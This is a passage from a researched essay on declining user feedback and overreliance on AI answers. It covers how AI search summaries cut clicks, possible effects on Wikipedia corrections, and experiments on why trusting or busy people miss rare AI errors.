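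In half of the cases, the AI asked a clarifying question before it answered. Participants then noticed 40% of the errors instead of 50%, and reported 30% of all errors instead of 38%. In both conditions they reported about three of every four errors they noticed, so reports seem to have fallen because participants noticed fewer errors, not because they were more reluctant to speak up. This fits the argument's second premise, that people who check less will report less, although the experiment varied the AI's behaviour and not how much people trusted it. It also means that a company could reduce the objections it receives by adding a feature that many users would welcome.

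These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because two thirds of the responses in the experiment contained an error, and errors are normally rarer. Some participants may also have convinced themselves afterwards that they had noticed a mistake at the time.

The two figures have different denominators, but the gap between a reporting rate of 72% and a button that Google's developers pressed for 0.6% of answers is still too large to ignore. Part of the explanation may be that someone who types a correction can expect a better answer within seconds, whereas someone who presses thumbs-down mostly helps the company and its other users. If so, typed corrections should decline less than ratings as long as people notice the errors.

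### Is feedback falling?

These studies show that user feedback is scarce, but not that users object less often than they used to. The Google study covers nine weeks, and Potts and Sudhof report one set of figures for about a year of conversations. No comparable public rates seem to exist for search summaries or customer-service bots, for any period.

Comparing separate studies wouldn't reveal a trend either, because the rate varies so much between products. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback in users' messages was more frequent in WildChat than in LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot conversations. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also extracts feedback from whole conversations, but focuses mainly on the feedback's value.

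The ratings that Sharma and colleagues used are the closest available data to a time series. Thumbs-up made up 75.7% and 73.4% of Claude ratings in the first two months, beginning in October 2024, and 79.8% of all 563,612 ratings up to November 2025. Thumbs-down therefore fell somewhat as a share of ratings. That could reflect better answers, less critical users or a change in who rates. Determining whether people rate less often would also require the number of answers they received each month.

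The ChatGPT study, in which good interactions became increasingly common according to eDiscovery Today, has the same limitation.

In Karnam and colleagues' data, which run from December 2022 to January 2026, the share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This does not necessarily mean that users became more deferential. The trend became much stronger after the release of GPT-4o, and users can only follow suggestions that the model makes, so the rise may partly reflect more suggestions. Accepting an offer to turn a list into a table is also different from believing a claim without checking it. Across the whole period, users ignored a suggestion in 24.6% of turns and followed one in 18.3%.

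Participants in the same collection could also donate the list of answers they had rated. Researchers could then match these lists to the dated conversations to help settle whether the same people rate fewer answers as they get used to ChatGPT. OpenAI's public figures on ChatGPT use now run to September 2026 and break messages down by purpose and region. The company could add a monthly rate of thumbs-down ratings and typed corrections.

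Even that rate could fall simply because the answers had improved. To show that users object to a smaller share of errors, researchers would have to check a sample of answers each year, find the wrong ones and count how many drew an objection. If users objected to 1% of errors and that share then halved, researchers would need about 4,700 wrong answers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one answer in ten were wrong, they would have to check about 47,000 answers a year to find that many. If users objected to a third of errors, as they did in the clarifying-question experiment, about 100 wrong answers from each year would be enough to detect a drop by half.

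## What is lost when readers of AI summaries do not click

Few people rate an answer or type a correction, but search companies have always had plenty of clicks. AI summaries have made clicks rarer. Researchers have measured this change more carefully than any change in ratings or complaints, and one team ran a randomised experiment. It is harder to establish how useful the lost clicks were for finding errors.

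### What a search company can learn from a click

Suppose someone searches for a bus timetable, skips the first two results and opens the third. The search company can infer that the third looked more useful to her than the two above it. If she comes back within seconds and opens the fifth, the third page probably disappointed her. One visit is weak evidence, but thousands of visits for the same query can show which page people prefer, and engineers can then rank that page higher. Google's Pandu Nayak testified in the US government's search antitrust case that a system called Navboost uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank pages.

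Clicks have always been an imperfect measure of quality. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google. The students looked mostly at the top results. When the researchers secretly swapped the first two, students still tended to click whichever came first, even if the other was more relevant, which the researchers attributed to trust in Google's ranking. Clicks were still a reasonable guide to relevance when the researchers compared the result a student clicked with the skipped results above it.

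Readers also favour websites they know. Ieong, Mishra and colleagues, in *Domain Bias in Web Search* (2012), found that a result's domain could reverse people's preference between two results about a quarter of the time.

A common way to correct click rates for a result's position is to treat the rate as the probability that a user looks at the result multiplied by the probability that she clicks it once she has seen it. Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth, and 9% of users click each one. Then 10% of the users who see the first result click it, compared with 30% of those who see the fifth. An AI summary at the top of the page complicates this correction because fewer people look at anything below it.

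Even a perfectly corrected click rate measures relevance, not truth. Users click before reading the page, and a page with the wrong museum date can hold their attention as long as one with the right date.

### How much summaries reduce clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. These adults clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

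Pew had the address and time of each visit but not the pages these people saw, so it ran the same 68,879 searches again in April and counted a click when the next address matched a link on the new page. If a result had dropped off the first page by April, a click on it counted as leaving for some other site. Pew also collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it missed some clicks on the rest. The click percentages are therefore probably too low, with or without a summary.

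The comparison doesn't show that summaries cause people to click less either, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. Pew found them on 8% of searches with one or two words, 53% of those with ten or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of her bank wants its website and has to click, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound only needs a number and might not have clicked even before summaries existed.

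Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tried to allow for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model that adjusted for the length and form of each query and each person's general habits. For short queries that weren't questions, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary appeared. The odds of ending the session were about 60% higher with a summary for queries that weren't questions, but only about 18% higher for questions. People who asked questions were already more likely to stop after one page, perhaps because Google had long answered many questions directly. The researchers make no causal claim, and their model couldn't include what each person wanted to know.

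Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid this problem through randomisation in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them install a browser extension. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The study tracked each group for two weeks in January and February 2026.

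| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, where it had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, where Google had an overview to show | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, where it had none | 50% | 47% |

When Google's AI overviews appeared, on about 42% of searches, they reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On searches without an overview, the group whose extension removed overviews behaved almost the same as the other group.

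The table also reduces the doubt about Pew's result. In a simple comparison among people who could see overviews, searches with an overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). The fall in the randomised comparison is almost the same, so differences between queries explain very little of it. They explain a little more of the gap in searches without a click, which is 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the randomised one.

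Google had disputed such findings before the experiment. In August 2025, its head of Search wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*), and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly come back. She gave no figures and attributed the stability partly to people searching more.

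More searching could make up for fewer clicks per search. Across all searches, Agarwal and Sen counted 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, so people would have to search 23% more to produce as many clicks. Participants who could see overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, only five more than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The total number of clicks could still hold steady, because habits may change more over a year than over two weeks and the number of people using Google may grow. The experiment offers less support for the claim about quality, because people who clicked stayed on the page for about as long in both groups.

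A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chat interface, for every search. They made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to do without links.

### A satisfied reader and a misled one

Reid gives the example of someone who asks when the next full moon is and doesn't click because the answer on the results page is enough. Search researchers call this *good abandonment*. Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google explored the idea in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), when search companies generally took a search without a click as a bad sign.

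In Google's records, good abandonment, where a reader leaves without clicking because the results page answered her question, looks the same as a visit from a reader who believed the wrong museum date and closed the tab. A misled reader may never discover the error either. If the overview gives the date of the full moon a day late, the moon will still look nearly full, and a reader disappointed by her photograph of it will probably blame the weather rather than the overview.

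A missing click is poor evidence even if some readers do become suspicious. Suppose that 9% of overviews are wrong, that 8% of readers click a result when the overview is right, and that twice as many click when it is wrong because something looks odd. These click rates are invented, apart from the 8%, which is close to Pew's figure. In 10,000 searches:

| | Overview right | Overview wrong | Share wrong |
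|---|---|---|---|
| Reader clicks | 728 | 144 | 16.5% |
| Reader leaves | 8,372 | 756 | 8.3% |

When a reader leaves without clicking, the chance that the overview was wrong falls only from 9% to 8.3%, so Google learns almost nothing. A click raises the chance to 16.5%, which is a useful hint, and a query with an unusually high click rate might be worth checking.

If readers came to trust overviews so much that wrong ones no longer looked odd, only 8% would click, whether the overview was right or wrong. Total clicks would fall from 872 to 800, a drop of 8%, which a company could easily attribute to better answers. But the clicks would no longer indicate which overviews were wrong. Conversely, a large drop in clicks could remove little information about errors, because most of the lost clicks may come from readers who only wanted a simple fact, such as the date of the full moon, and got it.

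### The reader's own check

Only some lost clicks are lost checks. Without a summary, a reader usually has to open a page to get an answer. If she opens one page and believes it, she has relied on its author instead of Google's AI, without checking anything. She does see who wrote the page, when, and what surrounds the sentence she wanted. If she opens a second page and it disagrees with the first, she knows at least one is wrong. A summary can hide that disagreement by giving a single answer.

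Checking the ordinary results doesn't fully replace opening the summary's sources. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results. To trace a claim to one of those domains, a reader has to use the summary's links, which people in Pew's panel rarely did. In the experiment, those links accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

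Agarwal and Sen also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information, which bears more directly on deference. On searches with a visible overview, people who trusted it more (at least 4 on a five-point scale) made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the rest. When the extension hid the overviews, the gap was only about 0.02. This change is consistent with trusting people clicking less because they accept the overview, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

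The pattern was clearer for people who felt comfortable using AI tools. They made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than others when overviews were visible and about 0.01 fewer when they were hidden. The change in this gap was only just statistically significant, and it was one of five such comparisons. The researchers randomised the overviews, not people's attitudes, so some other trait of people comfortable with AI could explain the difference. The result is still some of the most direct evidence for the argument's first premise, and it comes from people who were doing their own searches and mostly didn't notice the intervention.

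Participants didn't seem to miss the overviews or the page visits that overviews replaced. After two weeks, both groups gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that overviews bring users no measurable benefit. But the survey measured only how people felt about their searches, and nobody tested whether they had found the right answers. An overview that is right nine times in ten could be more accurate than the page a hurried reader would have opened instead. If so, people who stopped clicking would end up with fewer false beliefs, even though they would have fewer chances to catch an error.

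### The search company's evidence

When an overview appeared at the top of the page, the highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. The first result got 0.23 clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.12 with it visible. The second fell from 0.09 to 0.04, and the third from 0.05 to 0.02. All three lost about half their clicks or a little more, and their order stayed the same. When the overview appeared lower down, clicks didn't fall, though Google may place overviews lower for queries where people would have clicked anyway.

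Losing clicks matters more for rare queries than for popular ones, where half as many clicks are still plenty for ranking pages. Google still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, according to Reid. But if 20 people a month type a particular question, Google might get about 12 clicks without overviews and 7 or 8 with them, which leaves very little evidence for choosing between ten results. Long queries are the most likely to bring up an overview, and fewer people type the same long query, so the loss probably falls most heavily on queries that already got few clicks.

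Poorer ranking could in turn affect the overviews, because Google's ranking systems help supply the pages that overviews draw on. No study seems to have measured whether this happens. A search company could regain some evidence about relevance by hiding the overview on a small random share of searches, much as Agarwal and Sen did with their extension, and seeing which pages people choose. It would still have to check by other means whether the overviews were true.

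Some of the data on what readers do also moves from the websites that supplied the information to the companies that run search and AI products. In AI Mode, for example, a reader with doubts can type a follow-up question, which Google can record. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points out that as people read more inside search and AI products, the companies behind those products keep a larger share of this data.

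### Mistakes on the pages behind the summary

An AI overview can be wrong because a page it draws on is wrong. The best person to fix the page is its owner or, on Wikipedia, any reader who notices the error. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes that Wikipedia's most successful way of gaining contributors is for someone to read an article, notice an error or a gap, and click "edit". A reader who gets the same wrong fact from an overview sees no edit button, and if she sends feedback to Google, Wikipedia's editors don't receive it.

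Only a tiny share of readers take that step. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month and about 273,000 edit it, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. Pew and Chapekis's team both studied readers on Google, where Wikipedia is one of the three sites that overviews cite most, so an uncorrected mistake on Wikipedia can reach many Google users.

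Wikipedia has lost readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's review of the encyclopedia's first 25 years. Visits from search engines fell from 48% of human traffic in 2022 to 36% in 2025, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026).

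Outside estimates of web traffic are less reliable than Wikimedia's own records. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) simulated ways that estimation firms might process their data, and in one case the reported traffic rose while the true traffic fell. Similar errors could affect the widely quoted figure that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* repeats this figure, which comes from one such firm's data.

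Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the timing of Google's rollout to estimate how much of Wikipedia's loss comes from overviews. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers compared changes in search engine visits up to December 2024 for about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. Search visits to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

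This method assumes that the languages would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers' tests show that the result becomes doubtful if another influence after May 2024 exceeded about 40% of the largest earlier divergence between English and German, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger loss of 16.5%. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the randomised experiment makes 5% believable. If overviews appeared on a third of American searches that could lead to Wikipedia and cut clicks by 38%, English Wikipedia would lose about 5% of its visits from search.

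#### Fewer readers, but perhaps not fewer corrections

The evidence on editing is much weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that after ChatGPT launched, articles similar to what it would write lost views compared with less similar articles. Edits to these articles, especially newer ones, also seemed to fall, but the result was inconclusive. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reviews such research and describes the effects on editing as muted.

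Henner reports that new Wikipedia registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, from 317,000 to 202,000 a month, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, let alone AI Overviews, and Henner doubts that AI summaries are the main cause of Wikipedia's lost readers. He thinks younger people have moved away from searching and reading articles altogether. He also believes that Wikipedia's quality has never been better, but worries about how long a shrinking group of volunteers can keep it up.

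None of these figures measures corrections. Overviews are more likely to keep away a dentist who would have visited once and fixed a wrong dose than a committed volunteer who reformats a thousand articles. Losing the dentist's correction would hardly change the total number of edits.

A rough calculation shows how losing passing readers could delay corrections. Suppose a Wikipedia article gets 1,000 visits a month and contains an error that one reader in 10,000 would notice and fix. The error would last ten months on average. If visits fell by 5%, it would last about two weeks longer. If every visit came from a search that now shows an overview, and visits fell by 38%, it would last about six months longer. The delay would be small for Wikipedia as a whole, but it could be substantial for obscure articles that people find almost entirely by asking Google a question. Researchers could test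 this by using Wikipedia's public edit histories to compare how long known errors lasted on articles that lost many search visits and on articles that lost few.

Other websites depend on readers to report errors by writing to the author or leaving a comment, and no public study seems to count those messages. Fewer visits also mean less money to pay the people who would act on the messages. Well over half of the pages that overviews cite carry advertising, according to Xu and colleagues. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that the company cut 21% of its staff as a result. Much of that fall may predate overviews, but whatever the cause, a newsroom with fewer editors will be slower to correct its old articles.

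Discussion sites could lose or gain participants. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and point out bad answers, the number of questions dropped sharply after the release of ChatGPT. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found overviews increased both the number of comments and the number of people commenting on Reddit. Overviews often link to Reddit threads that ordinary results would have placed lower, so more people who can recognize a mistaken comment there may now see it.

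## Why people who trust an answer miss its errors

In the randomised search experiment, people who felt comfortable with AI clicked less when the page showed a summary, but nobody measured how many errors they missed. The argument's second premise, that people who accept answers unchecked notice and report fewer errors, has much stronger evidence than its first, that more people are accepting answers unchecked.

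### Are people checking less?

The number of unchecked answers has almost certainly risen, because far more people use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use a leading AI system every week, and say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But new users also send complaints, so if they check answers as often as earlier users did, the provider still hears about the same share of errors. Oversight suffers only if people check a smaller share of answers than they used to.

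Experience with a reliable tool could lead people to trust it more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

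If the tool had kept its success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. People valued the tool more when it made fewer errors, but by much less than its record seemed to justify. Success also depended on the instructions people wrote, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they checked its work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of AI about checking its work. One said they examined an AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

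To show that checking has declined more widely, researchers would have to measure it the same way at least twice. Anthropic (2026) intends its AI Fluency Index, which counts habits such as checking facts in conversations with Claude, as a baseline for later comparisons, but the index so far covers only one week.

Records of past incidents don't settle the question either. For *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures and harms, and label those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checks. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but the researchers describe their share of all incidents only as sustained. This pattern could arise if people used AI more but checked it as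 often as before. The database also can't include errors that nobody discovered.

A survey could ask people how carefully they check, but different people's answers may be hard to compare. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who generally rated their own thoroughness higher did not reliably spend longer on the work or run more tests. But when participants said they had been more thorough than usual, they generally had spent longer and tested more. A survey that questioned the same people every year might therefore detect a decline that a comparison between different people would miss.

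### Where attention goes

Much of the research on complacency is about people who supervise machines, such as pilots using an autopilot. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated attention as central to why these people miss the machines' failures, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*.

Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them closely. If one task is automated and has been going well, she can turn to the others, and usually nothing bad happens. She gets more done, and each hour without a problem makes it seem safer to look away. When the automation fails, she is busy with something else or only glancing at the display.

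People can miss errors without being lazy or thinking highly of the machine. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people rely more on automation when their workload is high, and that they often consciously decide to rely on a system they know is imperfect. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

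*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted an automated system more were less effective at monitoring it. It also describes an experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the system was more reliable. Even people with an unreliable system detected fewer than those who did the task by hand, so automation itself seems to make people somewhat worse at detecting failures. Both experts and novices become complacent.

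A chatbot user reads one answer at a time and decides whether to check it, rather than watching a display for hours. But checking still takes attention away from her task, and if the last twenty answers seemed fine, she has little reason to stop and check the next one.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people whose whole task is to find something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a typical experiment, people look at pictures and say whether each contains a target, such as a T among many Ls. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that people who miss 10% of the targets when these are common can miss 30% to 40% when researchers make them rare and change nothing else. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people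 miss 40% or more when a target appears in at most one picture in ten. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they say they have found one, and they may give up the search sooner. This is understandable, because if only one picture in ten contains a target, someone who always answers "nothing there" is right 90% of the time. People also raise fewer false alarms.

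The same thing could happen when a system becomes more accurate. Suppose 500 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong and a careful reader misses 10% of the errors, or 50. The provider then improves the system until only 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, but she now misses 35% of the errors, or 35. Errors have fallen by 80%, but the errors she misses have fallen by only 30%, because the noticing rate d has dropped from 90% to 65%.

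Errors in AI answers may already be rare enough for this to matter. The 9% error rate that Oumi found for Google's overviews is close to the 10% that several of these experiments use for their rare targets.

Unlike chatbot users, though, people in many of these experiments are told after each picture whether they were right, which teaches them that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards, abnormal blood cells and unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they did the reverse, including more borderline cases in a category as it became rarer.

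Users get no feedback from a chatbot about which of its answers were wrong. That may protect them from learning how rare errors are, but it could also make errors seem rarer than they are, because someone who has received ten wrong answers and discovered one will remember only that one.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even without feedback. They had 60 people each search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups.

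People's minds may wander less with a chatbot than in this experiment, because answers to their own questions are more interesting than 1,400 pictures of Ls. The experiment is more like the job of approving hundreds of AI-written labels or forms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label data for AI systems showed the same pattern, missing fewer targets and raising more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but it didn't help in one condition where 10% of items were targets, because individuals there already missed more than half of them.

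Automation can fail far less often than any of these targets appear. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in ten million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure. At that rate, a supervisor might work a whole career without seeing a failure.

### Checking an AI's reading of a table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to everyday office work. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from the table, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

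Every participant checked ten tables. For the first three, the AI's figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Four of the other seven figures were wrong, and the results cover only these seven. The researchers also randomly decided who had to type in the right value after marking a figure as wrong, and who could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

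People who had to type the right value accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to tick a box, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but a regression that adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they spent showed no clear difference.

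Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people over-rely on AI. They mention that the extra effort made people less likely to correct errors, but leave out the drop in false corrections. If a provider's feedback form asked for the right answer, the provider might also lose both valid and mistaken complaints. Beck's team can't tell whether people noticed fewer errors or noticed them but avoided the typing, because in either case they would tick "correct".

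Scores of 66% and 68% are not much better than the 57% someone would have scored by rejecting all seven figures without looking, since four of them were wrong.

Whether the first three figures were correct or wrong didn't change how careful people were with the later ones. This is somewhat surprising if people become complacent by watching a system succeed. But three examples may not be enough to change an opinion that people already hold. More than half of the later figures were wrong, so anyone who began with a good impression of the AI soon had reasons to revise it.

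Beck's bonus made no difference either. It depended on overall accuracy, so people gained as much from accepting a correct figure as from catching a wrong one. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others did help people find rare ones, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

People's opinions of AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, although the sceptics rejected more correct figures. This link between a favourable view of AI and a lower objection rate supports the second premise quite directly. However, the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for another reason, such as being more used to reading tables.

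More than half of the participants had not answered the questions about their attitudes to AI, and they performed much like those who favoured it. A company that recruits reviewers without asking about these attitudes could therefore end up with people who are fairly trusting of AI.

The kind of error affected how often people caught it more than any condition the researchers varied. People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had supposedly got digits wrong, such as by confusing two of them. They caught about 77% when the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions on the screen to see that a figure didn't count.

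Distrust would not have helped much with those definitions, because a suspicious reader without the necessary knowledge rejects good answers along with bad ones. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know an accounting rule about purchased electricity.

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without the AI's figures, so they can't tell how much the figures misled people. Wrong figures were also so common that the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when an AI is nearly always right.

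### When the work looks finished

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic looked for signs that users were checking Claude's answers in real conversations. It used Claude to classify 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

Users gave more direction in these conversations. The share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations, and the share who gave examples was 13.4 points higher. But they examined the result less:

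| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Pointed out missing context | 5.2 points lower |
| Checked facts | 3.7 points lower |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 3.1 points lower |

Anthropic offers several explanations. People may assume that work that looks finished is finished. They may be making something where facts matter less, such as the layout of an app. Or they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The figures for direction suggest another explanation for the first row of the table. Claude is missing less context when someone has already explained their goal and supplied examples.

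These explanations have different consequences for oversight. A user who runs the code and finds that it crashes will probably return and say so. If a colleague finds a mistake in the draft and corrects it by hand, Anthropic may never hear of it. If everybody believes the draft because it looks good, nobody notices the mistake. The index can't separate these cases because it covers only what people typed to Claude. It also excludes conversations that ended after one message, and early adopters probably make up a large part of the sample.

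Dissanayake and colleagues could separate some of them because they knew in advance which work was faulty. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the automatic tests fail. Others passed the tests, so participants could find them only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying their own examples. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions.

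Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a provider had asked them whether the agent had done a good job on those 43 tasks, most of their answers would have been favourable, even though the code was still faulty.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

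Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between. These numbers are small, and across all the tasks participants were no better at finding hidden faults after a failed test than before one (40% against 39%). If the short-lived effect is real, though, it gives another reason to expect the noticing rate to fall as systems improve, because users will see fewer failures that remind them to check.

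Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may account for part of the gain, but people who use AI at work might also benefit from learning what they missed. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether their employees depend too much on AI. An employer could plant errors for this purpose, but a company that planted them in its chatbot's answers to the public would be harming the people it was testing.

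Some people become suspicious and accept the answer anyway, as in the experiment with clarifying questions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot that made deliberate errors. In one task, planning a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot suggested places that weren't in the city and gave wrong admission prices. People whose plans contained more of these errors tended to paste whole paragraphs and edit little, while those with fewer often changed what they had pasted.

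In another task, ranking survival equipment, a small group of participants who relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time before typing to it, and then adopted its answer. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its ranking with convincing but false reasons, so a chatbot that admits mistakes might have done better. A provider reading such a log would see a question, a confident explanation and no further objection, and could easily conclude that the explanation had cleared up a misunderstanding.

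### Complacent or sensible?

A user can miss an error without being complacent. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often measured complacency by whether people fail to detect an error or take too long to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues give a common definition of overreliance that includes adopting an output that turns out to be wrong. By these measures, someone who sensibly checks one answer in ten looks careless whenever an error is among the other nine. To judge her decision, we need to know how much effort a check would have taken and how much harm an error would have done.

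The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how long a check takes. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, but suppose a check takes five minutes and an agent writes faulty code in 5% of small tasks.

A woman asks the agent for a program to rename her holiday photos. She has a copy of the originals, so she would lose only 20 minutes if the program had a fault. With a 5% chance of a fault, skipping the check loses her one minute on average and saves her five, so her reliance on the agent is warranted.

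The treasurer of a sports club asks the same agent for a program to calculate members' refunds. If the program is faulty, he will spend ten hours tracing payments and writing apologies. Without a check, he would lose 30 minutes on average. A five-minute check that found only half of the faults would still save him 15 minutes on average, so he is complacent if he skips it.

If a new version of the agent writes faulty code in only 0.5% of tasks, skipping the check loses the treasurer three minutes on average. His reliance is now warranted, though his behavior has not changed. If a later update makes the agent worse again, he becomes complacent, still without doing anything differently. Because he no longer checks the code, he is unlikely to notice, and the company will not hear about it from him.

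This also means a better system can lower the noticing rate when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, each answer takes thirty seconds to check, as in the Bob Marley example, and users check whenever it is worthwhile and notice errors only when they check. Suppose also that the time they would lose to an error is spread evenly between zero and 20 minutes.

| Error rate | Answers checked | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Errors missed |
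|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

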